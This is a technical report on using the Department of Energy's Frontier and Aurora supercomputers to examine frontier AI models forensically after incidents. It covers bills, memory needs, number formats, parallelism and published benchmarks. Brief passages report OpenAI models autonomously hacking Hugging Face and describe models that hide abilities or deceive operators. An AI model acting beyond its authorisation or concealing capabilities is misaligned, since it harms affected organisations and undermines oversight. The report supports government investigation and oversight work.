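# Scientific Supercomputers and the Forensic Analysis of Frontier AI Models

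## What running and examining a very large model demands

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which make up the model together with a fairly short piece of code. The largest models have a trillion weights or more. Nobody can read the reasons for a model's behaviour directly from those numbers, and developers sometimes cannot explain what their own models have done.

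Forensic analysis of a model means examining it, with access to its weights, to establish what it did, why, and whether it would do it again. Without the weights, an investigator can send questions to the model through the developer's service but can't see how it produces its answers, and depends on the developer to keep the same version running. After a serious incident, a government may want its own experts to do the work on its own computers. The U.S. government's largest computers for open-ended technical work belong to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run Frontier (at Oak Ridge), Aurora (at Argonne) and El Capitan (at Lawrence Livermore). The department bought them for physics simulations of nuclear weapons, climate, materials and fusion. Simulations and language models place different demands on a computer, so it is unclear how well these machines would serve an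 investigation.

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, they cited a recent hack of the AI startup Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out autonomously and without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Either order would stop a model but wouldn't explain its behavior.

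### Proposals for testing at the national laboratories

The furthest-reaching proposal is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme for every system that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. On request, developers would have to hand over the code, training data, weights and a detailed account of the architecture. They could not release a system without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. A forensic team would ask for much the same material, although the programme's stated purpose is to estimate the likelihood of future incidents such as loss of control or deception of operators. The bill does not specify which computers the department would use, mention any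 laboratory or set aside money for machines.

The bill was introduced on 29 September 2025 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. As of June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no later action. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in mid-September the two sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. In October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a different kind of framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with continuous testing by government and outside groups. A committee aide told Roll Call that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, so the laboratories would presumably still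 do some of the work.

The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced on 29 July 2026, would use the laboratories explicitly, but for nuclear risks only. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), describes a seven-year programme covering developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. (The account in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) adds a threshold of 10^26 operations "per second". This must be a slip for a total, since the fastest scientific machines manage around 10^18 a second in double precision.)

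The current arrangement is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered" (Federal Register, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. This access need not include the weights. Hawley supported the order but wanted the reporting and monitoring in his own bill made law, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

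Supporters of a role for the Energy Department often cite its computers. The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), which Sen. Luján's office produced for an earlier bill, called the department the only federal agency with the computing and data resources to build and test advanced AI. The department's machines are very large, but whether they suit forensic work on AI models depends on what an investigator would do with them.

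### What an investigator does with the weights

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Every token passes through a stack of layers (61 in the V3 family from the Chinese company DeepSeek), and each layer multiplies it by large matrices of weights. The intermediate values are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

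Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Within a layer, the weights form many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and 384 experts, but each token uses only 32 billion parameters. The next token may need different experts, so all trillion parameters have to be in memory.

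The least demanding task in an investigation is loading the model, which means copying the weights from storage into the memory of enough processors to hold them. At 20 gigabytes a second, copying two terabytes takes under two minutes. The weights are useless without the code that specifies how to combine them, and a closed developer's code may be written for hardware that the laboratory does not own.

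The investigator next replays a recorded conversation. Feeding the entire log of prompts, replies and any tool output through the model in one pass gives the probability that the model assigned to each token it originally wrote. If those probabilities are extremely low, the log, the weights or the settings are wrong. If a word that led to the harm had a probability of only 3%, the outcome was largely a matter of chance. The investigator can instead cut the log off just before the harmful act and have the model continue from there many times to see how often it does the same thing. This takes a lot of computing when the behaviour is rare. If the model does something once in a thousand tries, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

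To find out why a model behaved as it did, investigators record its activations during a replay and look for signs of what it was representing at each point, or alter the activations and watch whether the behaviour changes. In DeepSeek's V3 family, the vector that passes from one layer to the next has 7,168 numbers. Saving it at all 61 layers, at two bytes a number, takes about 0.9 megabytes per token, or 87 gigabytes for a log of 100,000 tokens. Saving the values inside the layers would add several times as much. Storing this much data is inconvenient but manageable for a laboratory that keeps the output of climate simulations.

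A gradient measures how much an output would change if a particular activation or weight changed slightly, and it lets an investigator trace a decision back to its sources without trying every alteration separately. Computing gradients takes a second pass through the model in reverse, which requires roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and uses activations that the forward pass produced. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, the programs that load a model and answer requests, discard activations as they go and have no reverse pass, so this work needs different software.

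Retraining is the most demanding task because of the memory it requires. A model may have an ability that it does not show when asked, because it learned to refuse or is holding back, and further training on suitable examples can draw the ability out. This takes relatively little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a billion tokens of retraining on Kimi-K2.5 would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, two millionths of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

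### Number formats and the memory rule

The memory that a model's weights occupy is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The bytes depend on the number format.

Physics codes mostly use FP64, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits (8 bytes) and gives about 16 decimal digits. Simulations that take millions of small steps need this precision to limit the accumulation of rounding errors. Language models need far less. BF16 uses 16 bits, eight of them for the exponent, so it covers a huge range of magnitudes but has only two or three significant digits. FP8 uses 8 bits. FP4 uses 4, which allows only sixteen different codes, so to keep it usable the software stores a shared scale factor for each small block of weights, adding a few per cent to the total size. INT4 also uses 4 bits, but its values are evenly spaced integers.

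A trillion parameters take about 2 terabytes (TB) in BF16, 1 TB in FP8 and 0.5 TB in 4-bit form. Converting them to FP64 would increase this to 8 TB without adding information, because the extra digits would all be zeros.

Developers of closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download, rarely disclose parameter counts, so any calculation for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google starts from a guess. Open-weight models have published sizes. *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Georgiou, 2026) benchmarked four of them in February 2026, and the memory rule gives the following figures for each.

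| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.0 TB | 1.0 TB | 0.5 TB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 37 billion | 1.37 TB | 0.69 TB | 0.34 TB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 0.41 TB | 0.20 TB |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.47 TB | 0.24 TB | 0.12 TB |

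Developers have released newer open-weight models since then, so the largest has at least a trillion parameters and may have more. The memory needed for the weights grows in proportion to the parameter count, so a closed model with five trillion parameters would need 10 TB in BF16.

These weights should sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers package right next to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic (usually a GPU). Georgiou used AMD's MI325X accelerators, which have 256 gigabytes (GB) of HBM each. Eight of them hold 2,048 GB, so a trillion parameters in BF16 would fill nearly all of it and leave little memory for the rest of the computation. Georgiou ran Kimi-K2.5 in INT4 on four, with about half of their memory left free. Supercomputers group accelerators into nodes, which are servers with their own processors and network links. A node typically has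 four to eight GPUs, and a model too large for one node must be split across several.

Investigators cannot always use the smallest format. Georgiou reports that studies of the Llama family found FP8 effectively lossless, but those studies measured test scores. An investigator is examining one conversation, in which a slightly different probability at one token can change the rest of the reply. The safest choice is the format in which the developer ran the model when the incident happened, which is sometimes already a small one. Kimi-K2.5's INT4 weights, for example, come from training that took the 4-bit rounding into account, so a BF16 copy would be no more faithful.

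The hardware limits the choice further. Any accelerator can store 4-bit weights, but one without circuits for 4-bit arithmetic must unpack them into a larger format before multiplying, so it saves memory without gaining speed. Georgiou had to switch off AMD's optimised routines for Kimi-K2.5, partly because they rely on a 4-bit format that only AMD's next generation of chips supports. Qwen3-VL-235B had to run in BF16 because the dimensions of its image-processing component did not suit the FP8 routines. Both problems occurred on recent accelerators with current software, so older machines are likely to have more of them.

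### Memory beyond the weights

A running model also needs temporary memory for the text it is processing. At each layer, it computes keys and values for every token and uses them again when processing later tokens. Recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the inference engine stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations in progress.

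The size of the key-value cache per token depends on the model's design. In Llama-3.1-405B, each of the 126 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.5 MB per token, or 52 GB for a log of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek's engineers introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache. Georgiou credits it with a 93.3% reduction compared with the standard design. In the V3 family, the cache takes about 70 KB per token, or 7 GB for the same log.

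Rerunning one incident three thousand times would need an impossible amount of cache if each rerun kept its own copy of the log. Because every rerun starts from the same text, the engine can store that part once. SGLang has a mechanism for this kind of sharing, and repeated sampling from a single log is a nearly ideal use of it. Georgiou cites speed-ups of up to five times over vLLM on work with shared beginnings.

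Computing gradients takes more memory than running the forward pass alone. Even for gradients with respect to activations only, an investigator must store the forward pass's activations, or store some and recompute the rest, which saves memory but takes more time. Each weight also has its own gradient, so holding all the weight gradients at once for a trillion-parameter model takes another 2 TB in BF16.

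Not counting activations, full retraining takes seven to eight times as much memory as running the same model in BF16. The usual method stores the weights in BF16 (2 bytes), their gradients (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights (4 bytes), and two running averages that the training algorithm maintains for each weight (4 bytes each), for a total of 16 bytes per parameter. Software that applies each layer's gradients immediately and then discards them needs about 14. A trillion parameters therefore take 14 to 16 TB. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters needs just as much, because all these values must be stored for every expert, even those that are rarely used.

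An investigator can use less memory than full retraining needs by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, known as low-rank adapters. Only the added weights then need the extra memory that training requires. This is often enough to bring out an ability that is only slightly hidden. When it fails, the result does not show whether full retraining would have succeeded, and a government deciding whether a model is safe to run again may not want to accept that uncertainty.

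### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a model has two phases, which strain different parts of the machine. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the accelerator can process them together. In decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the layers. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) describes prefill as limited mainly by matrix arithmetic, and decoding as prone to bottlenecks in memory bandwidth, cache reads and repeated synchronisation between GPUs.

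A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 64 billion operations per token for Kimi-K2.5. Suppose Georgiou's four accelerators together sustain 10^15 operations a second. A log of 100,000 tokens then needs 6.4 seconds of arithmetic, and more in practice because the work of relating each token to earlier ones grows with the square of the log's length. Each accelerator can read 6 TB a second from its HBM, so the four together can read all 0.5 TB of weights in 0.02 seconds. Thousands of tokens share each reading, so memory speed does not limit the processing.

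When the same model writes a single token, the arithmetic takes 64 microseconds. But the accelerators must first fetch 32 billion weights, which occupy 16 GB in 4-bit form. At a combined 24 TB a second, that takes about 670 microseconds, ten times as long as the arithmetic. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so faster ones would not help. If the weights had to come from a processor's ordinary memory instead, over a link of 50 GB a second, each token would take a third of a second.

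An engine recovers much of the loss by generating many answers at once, so that one reading of the weights serves a whole batch. In Georgiou's tests, total output stopped growing at around 500 simultaneous requests for short texts and 100 to 200 for longer ones, which fits a limit on memory bandwidth. Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less than one might expect, because the tokens in a batch go to different experts and together may need nearly all the weights. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V3.2, with 37 billion active parameters, peaked at 15,343 tokens a second in those tests, while Llama-3.1-405B, with eleven times as many, reached 15,944. Georgiou concludes that throughput correlates with the number of active parameters, but these two results fit that conclusion poorly. Georgiou acknowledges that number formats, software routines and ways of splitting the models also varied.

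The computing time an investigation needs depends on the kind of replay. Scoring an existing log and recording the model's activations on it are all prefill, so a machine with high BF16 throughput does both quickly. Generating thousands of new continuations is mostly decoding, and its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

Double-precision (FP64) speed matters for neither prefill nor decoding. During prefill, the accelerator computes in BF16 or a smaller format, using either separate circuits from those behind a supercomputer's FP64 rating or the same circuits in a different mode. During decoding, memory access limits its speed. The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by an FP64 benchmark, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how well it would run a language model.

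### Splitting a model across GPUs

No single accelerator in these machines can hold a trillion-parameter model, so the software has to split it across several. Large installations usually combine the two main ways of doing this.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer. Each GPU holds a slice of each weight matrix, computes its share of the result, and then exchanges partial results with all the others before the next step can begin. In the standard scheme this happens twice per layer, for every token the model writes. Mirzaei and Mitra model the time for one layer as

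F / (P × γ) + k × (P − 1) × (α + M / (P × β))

where F is the arithmetic in the layer, P the number of GPUs, γ the speed of each, k the number of exchanges per layer, α the fixed delay in starting a transfer, M the size of the message and β the bandwidth between GPUs. Adding GPUs shrinks the first term and swells the second.

When the model is generating text, most of the communication time comes from the delay α. With 7,168 numbers per token, the message is only 14 kilobytes, which any modern link carries in well under a microsecond. But each of the 61 layers requires two exchanges across eight GPUs, so α enters the formula 854 times per token. Each extra microsecond of delay therefore adds nearly a millisecond per token, which is longer than the four accelerators in the earlier example took to fetch the weights. Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication could take 30–40% of decoding time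 even over the fast links inside a server, and links between nodes have longer delays.

Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers instead. Each GPU or node holds a consecutive group of layers and passes its activations to the next one. Messages go only between neighbours, once per group, so slow links reduce speed much less. The drawback is that GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. A job with W pieces of work and P stages takes W + P − 1 intervals. With a single conversation and eight stages, each token takes eight intervals, and every GPU is idle for seven of them. With a hundred conversations at once, the job takes 107 intervals, and the GPUs are busy 93% of the time.

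Pipeline parallelism suits a long log because the engine can split the log into chunks and send them through one after another. Mirzaei and Mitra likewise find that pipeline parallelism is better for prefill and that tensor parallelism gives faster decoding. The common compromise is tensor parallelism within a node, where the links are fast, and pipeline parallelism between nodes. Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs.

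The division also affects how easily an investigator can access the activations. In a pure pipeline, each layer and all of its intermediate values are on one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, the values inside a layer are split across several GPUs, and the recording software has to reassemble them according to how the engine split them.

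## Frontier at Oak Ridge

Frontier was the first supercomputer to exceed 10^18 double-precision operations a second. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it from AMD chips for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs it and awards time on it to outside researchers. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 nodes. When Frontier had 9,408 nodes, OLCF put its total high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 4.6 petabytes, enough to hold about two thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model. An investigation would normally need only one or a few copies, so the design of each node matters more than the size of the machine.

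### Inside a node

Each node has a 64-core AMD processor with 512 GB of ordinary memory, and four AMD MI250X accelerators. An MI250X is two chips in one package, and software treats each chip as a separate GPU with 64 GB of HBM. A node therefore has eight of these chips and 512 GB of HBM. Papers about Frontier often call each chip a "GPU", which has caused confusion over how much of the machine an experiment used.

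How fast a half-GPU can fetch data depends heavily on where the data is.

| Where the data is | Peak bandwidth to one half-GPU |
| --- | --- |
| Its own HBM | 1,600 GB/s |
| The other half of the same accelerator | 200 GB/s |
| Another accelerator in the node | 50–100 GB/s |
| The node's ordinary memory | 36 GB/s |
| Another node | 12.5 GB/s if all eight half-GPUs communicate at once (100 GB/s per node) |

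Real programs get somewhat less than peak bandwidth. In tests on a Frontier node, OLCF (2023) measured 77–90% of peak for memory and 72–75% for the links between GPUs.

Ordinary memory is poorly suited to holding a model's weights because all eight half-GPUs share its 200 GB/s of bandwidth. The node's HBM supplies 12.8 TB/s in total, 64 times as much (AMD, 2023). Holding Llama-3.1-405B in HBM in BF16 therefore takes two nodes. A trillion-parameter model in BF16 would nearly fill the HBM of four nodes, so an investigator would request five or more to leave room for the KV cache.

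Each node also has two 1.92 TB solid-state drives. Reading from them at their peak speed of 5.5 GB/s, a node could reload its share of the weights in about a minute and a half if an inference engine crashed during a job. The drives are only for temporary copies, and Frontier's main file system deletes files after 90 days, so investigators would have to move anything they wanted to keep as evidence to the laboratory's archive. OLCF has a separate arrangement for export-controlled data and medical records, and a developer's secret weights might well need something similar.

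### Models in FP8 and FP4

The MI250X computes in FP64, FP32, FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers. Each half of the GPU has a theoretical peak of 191.5 trillion operations a second in the two 16-bit formats, eight times its ordinary FP64 rate of 23.9 trillion. AMD reported that Frontier scored 7.9 exaflops on a mixed-precision benchmark, a result that depends on this faster arithmetic. The chip has no circuits for FP8 or FP4.

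The MI250X replaces the smallest FP16 values with zero, and OLCF warns that this has prevented some models from training properly. OLCF recommends BF16, whose wider range makes such values rarer. An investigator replaying an FP16 model would want to check whether the developer's hardware had kept the smallest values.

Developers now publish many large models in FP8 or 4-bit formats, and there are two ways to run them on Frontier. One is to convert all the weights to BF16 beforehand. This loses almost nothing, since BF16 can represent every FP8 and FP4 value, although multiplying in the scale factors may cause small rounding errors. But it takes two to four times the memory. The weights of DeepSeek V3.2 would grow from 0.69 TB, which fits on two nodes, to 1.37 TB, which nearly fills three. Kimi-K2.5 would need five nodes instead of two. Conversion also slows decoding. The weights that Kimi-K2.5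 uses for each token occupy 64 GB in BF16. If the nodes work one after another in a pipeline, reading them takes at least 5 milliseconds, compared with 1.25 for the 4-bit version.

The other way is to leave the weights in the small format and have each GPU unpack them as it computes, which requires someone to write an unpacking routine. During decoding, a well-written routine can do much of the unpacking while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, and may even run faster than BF16. During prefill, it is harder to do the extra work without slowing the computation.

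*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) is the closest published test of unpacking. AMD uses the code gfx90a for both the MI250X and the nearly identical MI250. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. Its experts are in FP4, and most of the other weights are in FP8. In BF16 it would take 568 GB, more than the 512 GB of HBM on a Frontier node. In its published form, it ran on a single server with four MI250s, which has the same number of half-GPUs (eight) and the same amount of memory as a Frontier node. Earlier runs needed only four of the half-GPUs.

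With custom routines for the chip, the server produced 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 a second for 64 users at once. It read long prompts at about 10,000 tokens a second. It would therefore read a log of 100,000 tokens in about ten seconds, and at the 64-user speed it would generate three thousand reruns of a thousand tokens each in under 40 minutes. These speeds would be usable in an investigation, but they are well below what the memory allows. Even if each of the 13 billion active weights took a full byte, the single-user speed would use less than a tenth of the available bandwidth. Exchanges between GPUs, unpacking and the overhead of starting many small routines probably account for most of the gap.

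The work's subtitle begins with "Correctness Recovery", which suggests that the model did not compute correctly on this chip at first. Wrong output is a worse problem than slow output for an investigator, who could mistake an error in the port for strange behaviour by the model.

Neither method reproduces the developer's arithmetic exactly. Hardware that computes in FP8 rounds both the weights and the activations to 8 bits before each multiplication. Frontier would keep the activations in BF16, so its results would be slightly more precise than the originals. Software could imitate the original by rounding the activations to FP8, but this would be somewhat slower, and the GPUs would still add the products in a different order. A replay on Frontier would therefore have to rely more on how often the model does something over many runs than on an exact repeat of one conversation.

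### The trillion-parameter study

In Oak Ridge's best-known experiment with a very large language model, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues measured how fast Frontier could train models of 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, 2023). The largest had 128 layers, with vectors of 25,600 numbers passing between them. It was a generic GPT-style design without experts, so every token used all of the weights.

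The team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training program written for NVIDIA's GPUs. They translated its GPU code from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, to HIP, AMD's equivalent. Some components normally compile while the program is running. This did not work on AMD's software, so the team compiled them in advance. AMD's engineers helped supply versions of other libraries the program needed.

The researchers looked for a good way to split the models by running an automated search on the 175-billion-parameter one. Each trial lasted up to 20 minutes and used at most 16 nodes, and many ran out of memory. The amount of text entering the pipeline at a time had the largest effect on speed, followed by the degree of tensor parallelism. For the trillion-parameter model, they settled on the usual compromise of tensor parallelism across the eight half-GPUs of a node and pipeline parallelism across 64 nodes,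 with two layers on each. One copy of the model therefore occupied 512 half-GPUs.

Each training step sent 1,600 pieces of text through the pipeline's 64 stages. Idle time was only about 4% of useful time, according to the formula Dash and colleagues use.

The trillion-parameter model reached 61.2 trillion operations a second per half-GPU, or 31.96% of the theoretical peak. The smaller models reached 36% and 38%. Going from two copies of the largest model to six, with each copy processing its own text, did not reduce the speed per GPU.

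Part of the shortfall arises because the hardware didn't reach its advertised peak even in a simple test. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, timed plain multiplications of large matrices on one half of a GPU and measured at most 125 trillion operations a second, 65% of the advertised rate. The trillion-parameter run reached 49% of that measured maximum.

Dash and colleagues put the memory needed to train a trillion-parameter model at 24 TB in their introduction, but at a minimum of 14 TB in their table and conclusion. The lower figure counts 6 bytes per parameter for two copies of the weights, 4 for the gradient and 4 for the training algorithm's running average. It excludes activations and software overhead, and the paper does not explain the 10 TB difference. The table also seems to omit a second running average that Adam, the algorithm they used, normally keeps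 for each weight. Including it would bring the total to 18 TB. The discrepancy made no practical difference, because the 512 half-GPUs that held one copy of the model had nearly 33 TB between them.

The researchers wrote in the paper that they had not tried to train the models to completion, but many press reports wrongly said that Oak Ridge had trained a trillion-parameter model on a small part of Frontier. The speed test of the largest model lasted ten training steps. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, the training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what a finished model would need.

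The abstract also mentions "3072 MI250X GPUs". A footnote defines "GPU" as half of an accelerator. This matches the laboratory's account of 384 nodes, which contain exactly 3,072 half-accelerators. The run therefore used about 4% of Frontier. Reading the figure as whole accelerators would give 8%.

Dash and colleagues estimate that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. At the speed they measured on those 384 nodes, training would take about 20 years.

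Glenn Lockwood's *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* objected to the coverage at length. Lockwood, who had recently moved into AI systems design and admitted to reading the paper with help from ChatGPT, saw little in it that would be new to AI companies. The model was a standard one, the methods of splitting it were already common, and a similar exercise in 2021 had used a 30-trillion-parameter model on 512 NVIDIA GPUs. Lockwood also noted that the paper doesn't discuss storage. But Lockwood thought the demonstration mattered a great deal because earlier ones had all used NVIDIA hardware, and Oak Ridge had shown that AMD's GPUs and Frontier's network could do the work with mostly existing software. Lockwood concluded that AMD's GPUs were on par with NVIDIA's for training.

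Feiyi Wang, one of the leaders of the study, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough" and said that about 70% of the computing power had gone unused. An earlier NVIDIA result listed by Singh and colleagues supports this assessment. For a model of the same size, 3,072 A100 GPUs ran at 52% of their peak, or 163 trillion operations a second each, compared with 122 trillion for a whole MI250X in the Oak Ridge run. AMD's accelerator was clearly usable, but it was slower than the A100 despite having a higher theoretical peak.

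The forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates all ran at this size, which is the important result for forensic work. Frontier can therefore compute gradients through a trillion parameters and retrain a model of that size. At the measured speed, retraining a dense trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about nine hours on 384 nodes. However, Dash and colleagues started from an untrained model of their own design, while an investigator would have to load a model that someone else had designed and trained.

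### Retraining a real model

Singh and colleagues' training program, AxoNN, ran on Frontier at 1.38 exaflops in BF16 on 32,768 half-GPUs, which was only 22% of the peak. It sustained around 40% on 512 to 4,096 half-GPUs. A much smaller experiment is more relevant to an investigator. To study how models memorise their training data, the team took the published weights of several Llama models and trained them further on Wikipedia articles. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, ran on 128 half-GPUs, or 16 nodes. These nodes have 8.2 TB of HBM in total, and full retraining needs about 6.5 TB at 16 bytes per parameter.

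Afterwards the researchers gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. The 405-billion-parameter model did so for more than a tenth of the control articles, which were not in the extra training, so it must have memorised them before the team received it. This is close to a forensic finding, because it shows something about the model's past that its developer had not necessarily intended, though it comes from a single trial. The 405B model also memorised more slowly than the 70B model during the extra training, which the researchers attributed to using the same training settings for every size. An investigator trying to bring out a hidden ability could have the same problem and wrongly conclude that the model lacked it.

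The team also had software problems. In a 320-billion-parameter model, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak because PyTorch, the standard library for such work, used a data layout that AMD's routines handled badly. Changing the layout made that operation nearly eight times faster and cut the total computing time per training step from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. Training with Megatron-LM was unstable on Frontier, so the team switched to other model code. A team new to the machine and working to a deadline after an incident should expect to spend time on such problems.

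### Training with less network traffic

The links between Frontier's GPUs and between its servers are slow for its computing power. Compared with Frontier's servers, a DGX-A100, a standard eight-GPU NVIDIA server from 2020, has about three times the bandwidth between its GPUs and twice the bandwidth to other servers. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce the traffic over these links.

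Xu and colleagues started from ZeRO-3, a common way to train a model that is too large for one GPU. Each GPU stores a slice of the weights, the gradients and the training algorithm's running averages. When the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs collect the rest of that layer's weights from one another, use them and then discard them. On Frontier, most of this traffic crosses the network between nodes. A later variant, ZeRO++, compresses this traffic and keeps an extra copy of the weights within each node, so the backward pass does not need the network to collect weights. Xu and colleagues adapted ZeRO++ to AMD's GPUs and found it 40.5% faster than ZeRO-3.

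Their scheme follows the layout of the machine. It splits the weights only between the two halves of one accelerator, where the link carries 200 GB/s. It splits the gradients among the eight half-GPUs of a node and spreads the running averages, which the GPUs need less often, over all the nodes. On 48 nodes, a 20-billion-parameter model trained 70.7% faster than with ZeRO++ and 139.8% faster than with ZeRO-3. The speed per GPU fell only slightly as they added nodes, with a scaling efficiency of 0.94.

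The drawback is memory. With the weights split only two ways, each half-GPU must hold one byte per parameter for its half of the BF16-sized weights, up to half a byte for a compressed second copy, and a quarter of a byte for its share of the gradients. For 36 billion parameters, that comes to 63 of the 64 GB available, and Xu and colleagues give about 36 billion as the limit. The scheme therefore cannot retrain any of the four large models that Georgiou benchmarked. It also rounds weights and gradients to 8 or even 4 bits before sending them. This had little visible effect on training over 14 billion tokens, but it would be a poor choice for an investigator who wants the exact gradient behind one decision. The experiment is still useful for measuring how much Frontier's network slows training. Moving traffic off the slow links more than doubled the speed, which means that the GPUs had spent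 most of their time waiting.

### Software for running models

ROCm is AMD's software for programming its GPUs, the counterpart of NVIDIA's CUDA. Research groups on Frontier have tended to use old versions. Xu and colleagues used version 5.6, Singh and colleagues used 5.7, and the Oak Ridge study *Distributed Cross-Channel Hierarchical Aggregation for Foundation Models* (2025) still used 5.7. The inference engine vLLM needs ROCm 6.3 or later.

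vLLM's installation instructions, *GPU*, still list the MI200 series, which includes the MI250X, as supported hardware. The ready-made packages are for ROCm 7.0 and 7.2.1 and require version 2.35 or later of glibc, a basic Linux library, but Frontier's operating system derives from SUSE Linux 15.4, which comes with version 2.31. A team would therefore have to compile vLLM from source or run it in a container that includes its own libraries.

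A model that runs on Frontier may still run inefficiently. AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* gives tuning advice only for the MI300X and later chips. AMD optimised its fastest routines, a collection called AITER, for those generations, and the FP4 routines need the MI350X or MI355X. On other chips, vLLM uses more general code, much of it written in Triton, a language for GPU routines that compiles for many kinds of hardware. AMD reports that its AITER attention routines give 2.7 to 4.4 times the output of an older alternative for models like Llama, and 1.2 to 1.5 times the output of the Triton version for models like Kimi-K2.5. It measured those gains on accelerators newer than Frontier's, so they are only a rough guide to the performance Frontier's users miss.

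The difference can affect whether a model runs at all, as well as how fast. DeepSeek V3.2 uses a form of attention in which each token looks at only a selection of the earlier ones. According to AMD, the vLLM component for this works only on the MI300X and later, and AMD's guide lists no fallback. Unless someone writes the missing routines, the model probably can't run in vLLM on Frontier. The custom code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows that such work is possible, but it requires GPU specialists, and a closed model with an unusual design might need just as much work.

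Nobody appears to have published inference speeds on Frontier itself for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Singh and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B write short passages but did not report its speed. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), a benchmark from Argonne National Laboratory, tested the MI250 with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash test is more recent and used a larger model, but it too ran on MI250s in a single server. A trillion-parameter model in BF16 would need at least five Frontier nodes, and its speed would depend on links between nodes, which neither MI250 test used.

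## Aurora at Argonne

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has slightly more nodes than Frontier and uses Intel's chips instead of AMD's. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs it and opened it to general use in January 2025. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) report in *Aurora* that the machine has 10,624 nodes with 63,744 accelerators in total. As on Frontier, an investigation would need only a few nodes.

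### Twelve tiles to a node

Each node has two processors, which share 1 TB of ordinary memory, and six Intel Max 1550 accelerators, often called by their code name, Ponte Vecchio. A Max 1550 has two tiles, each with 64 GB of HBM, and AI software normally treats each tile as a separate GPU. A node therefore has twelve tiles and 768 GB of HBM, compared with 512 GB on Frontier. Three nodes could hold a trillion parameters in BF16 with about 0.3 TB to spare, provided the software can use all twelve tiles in each node.

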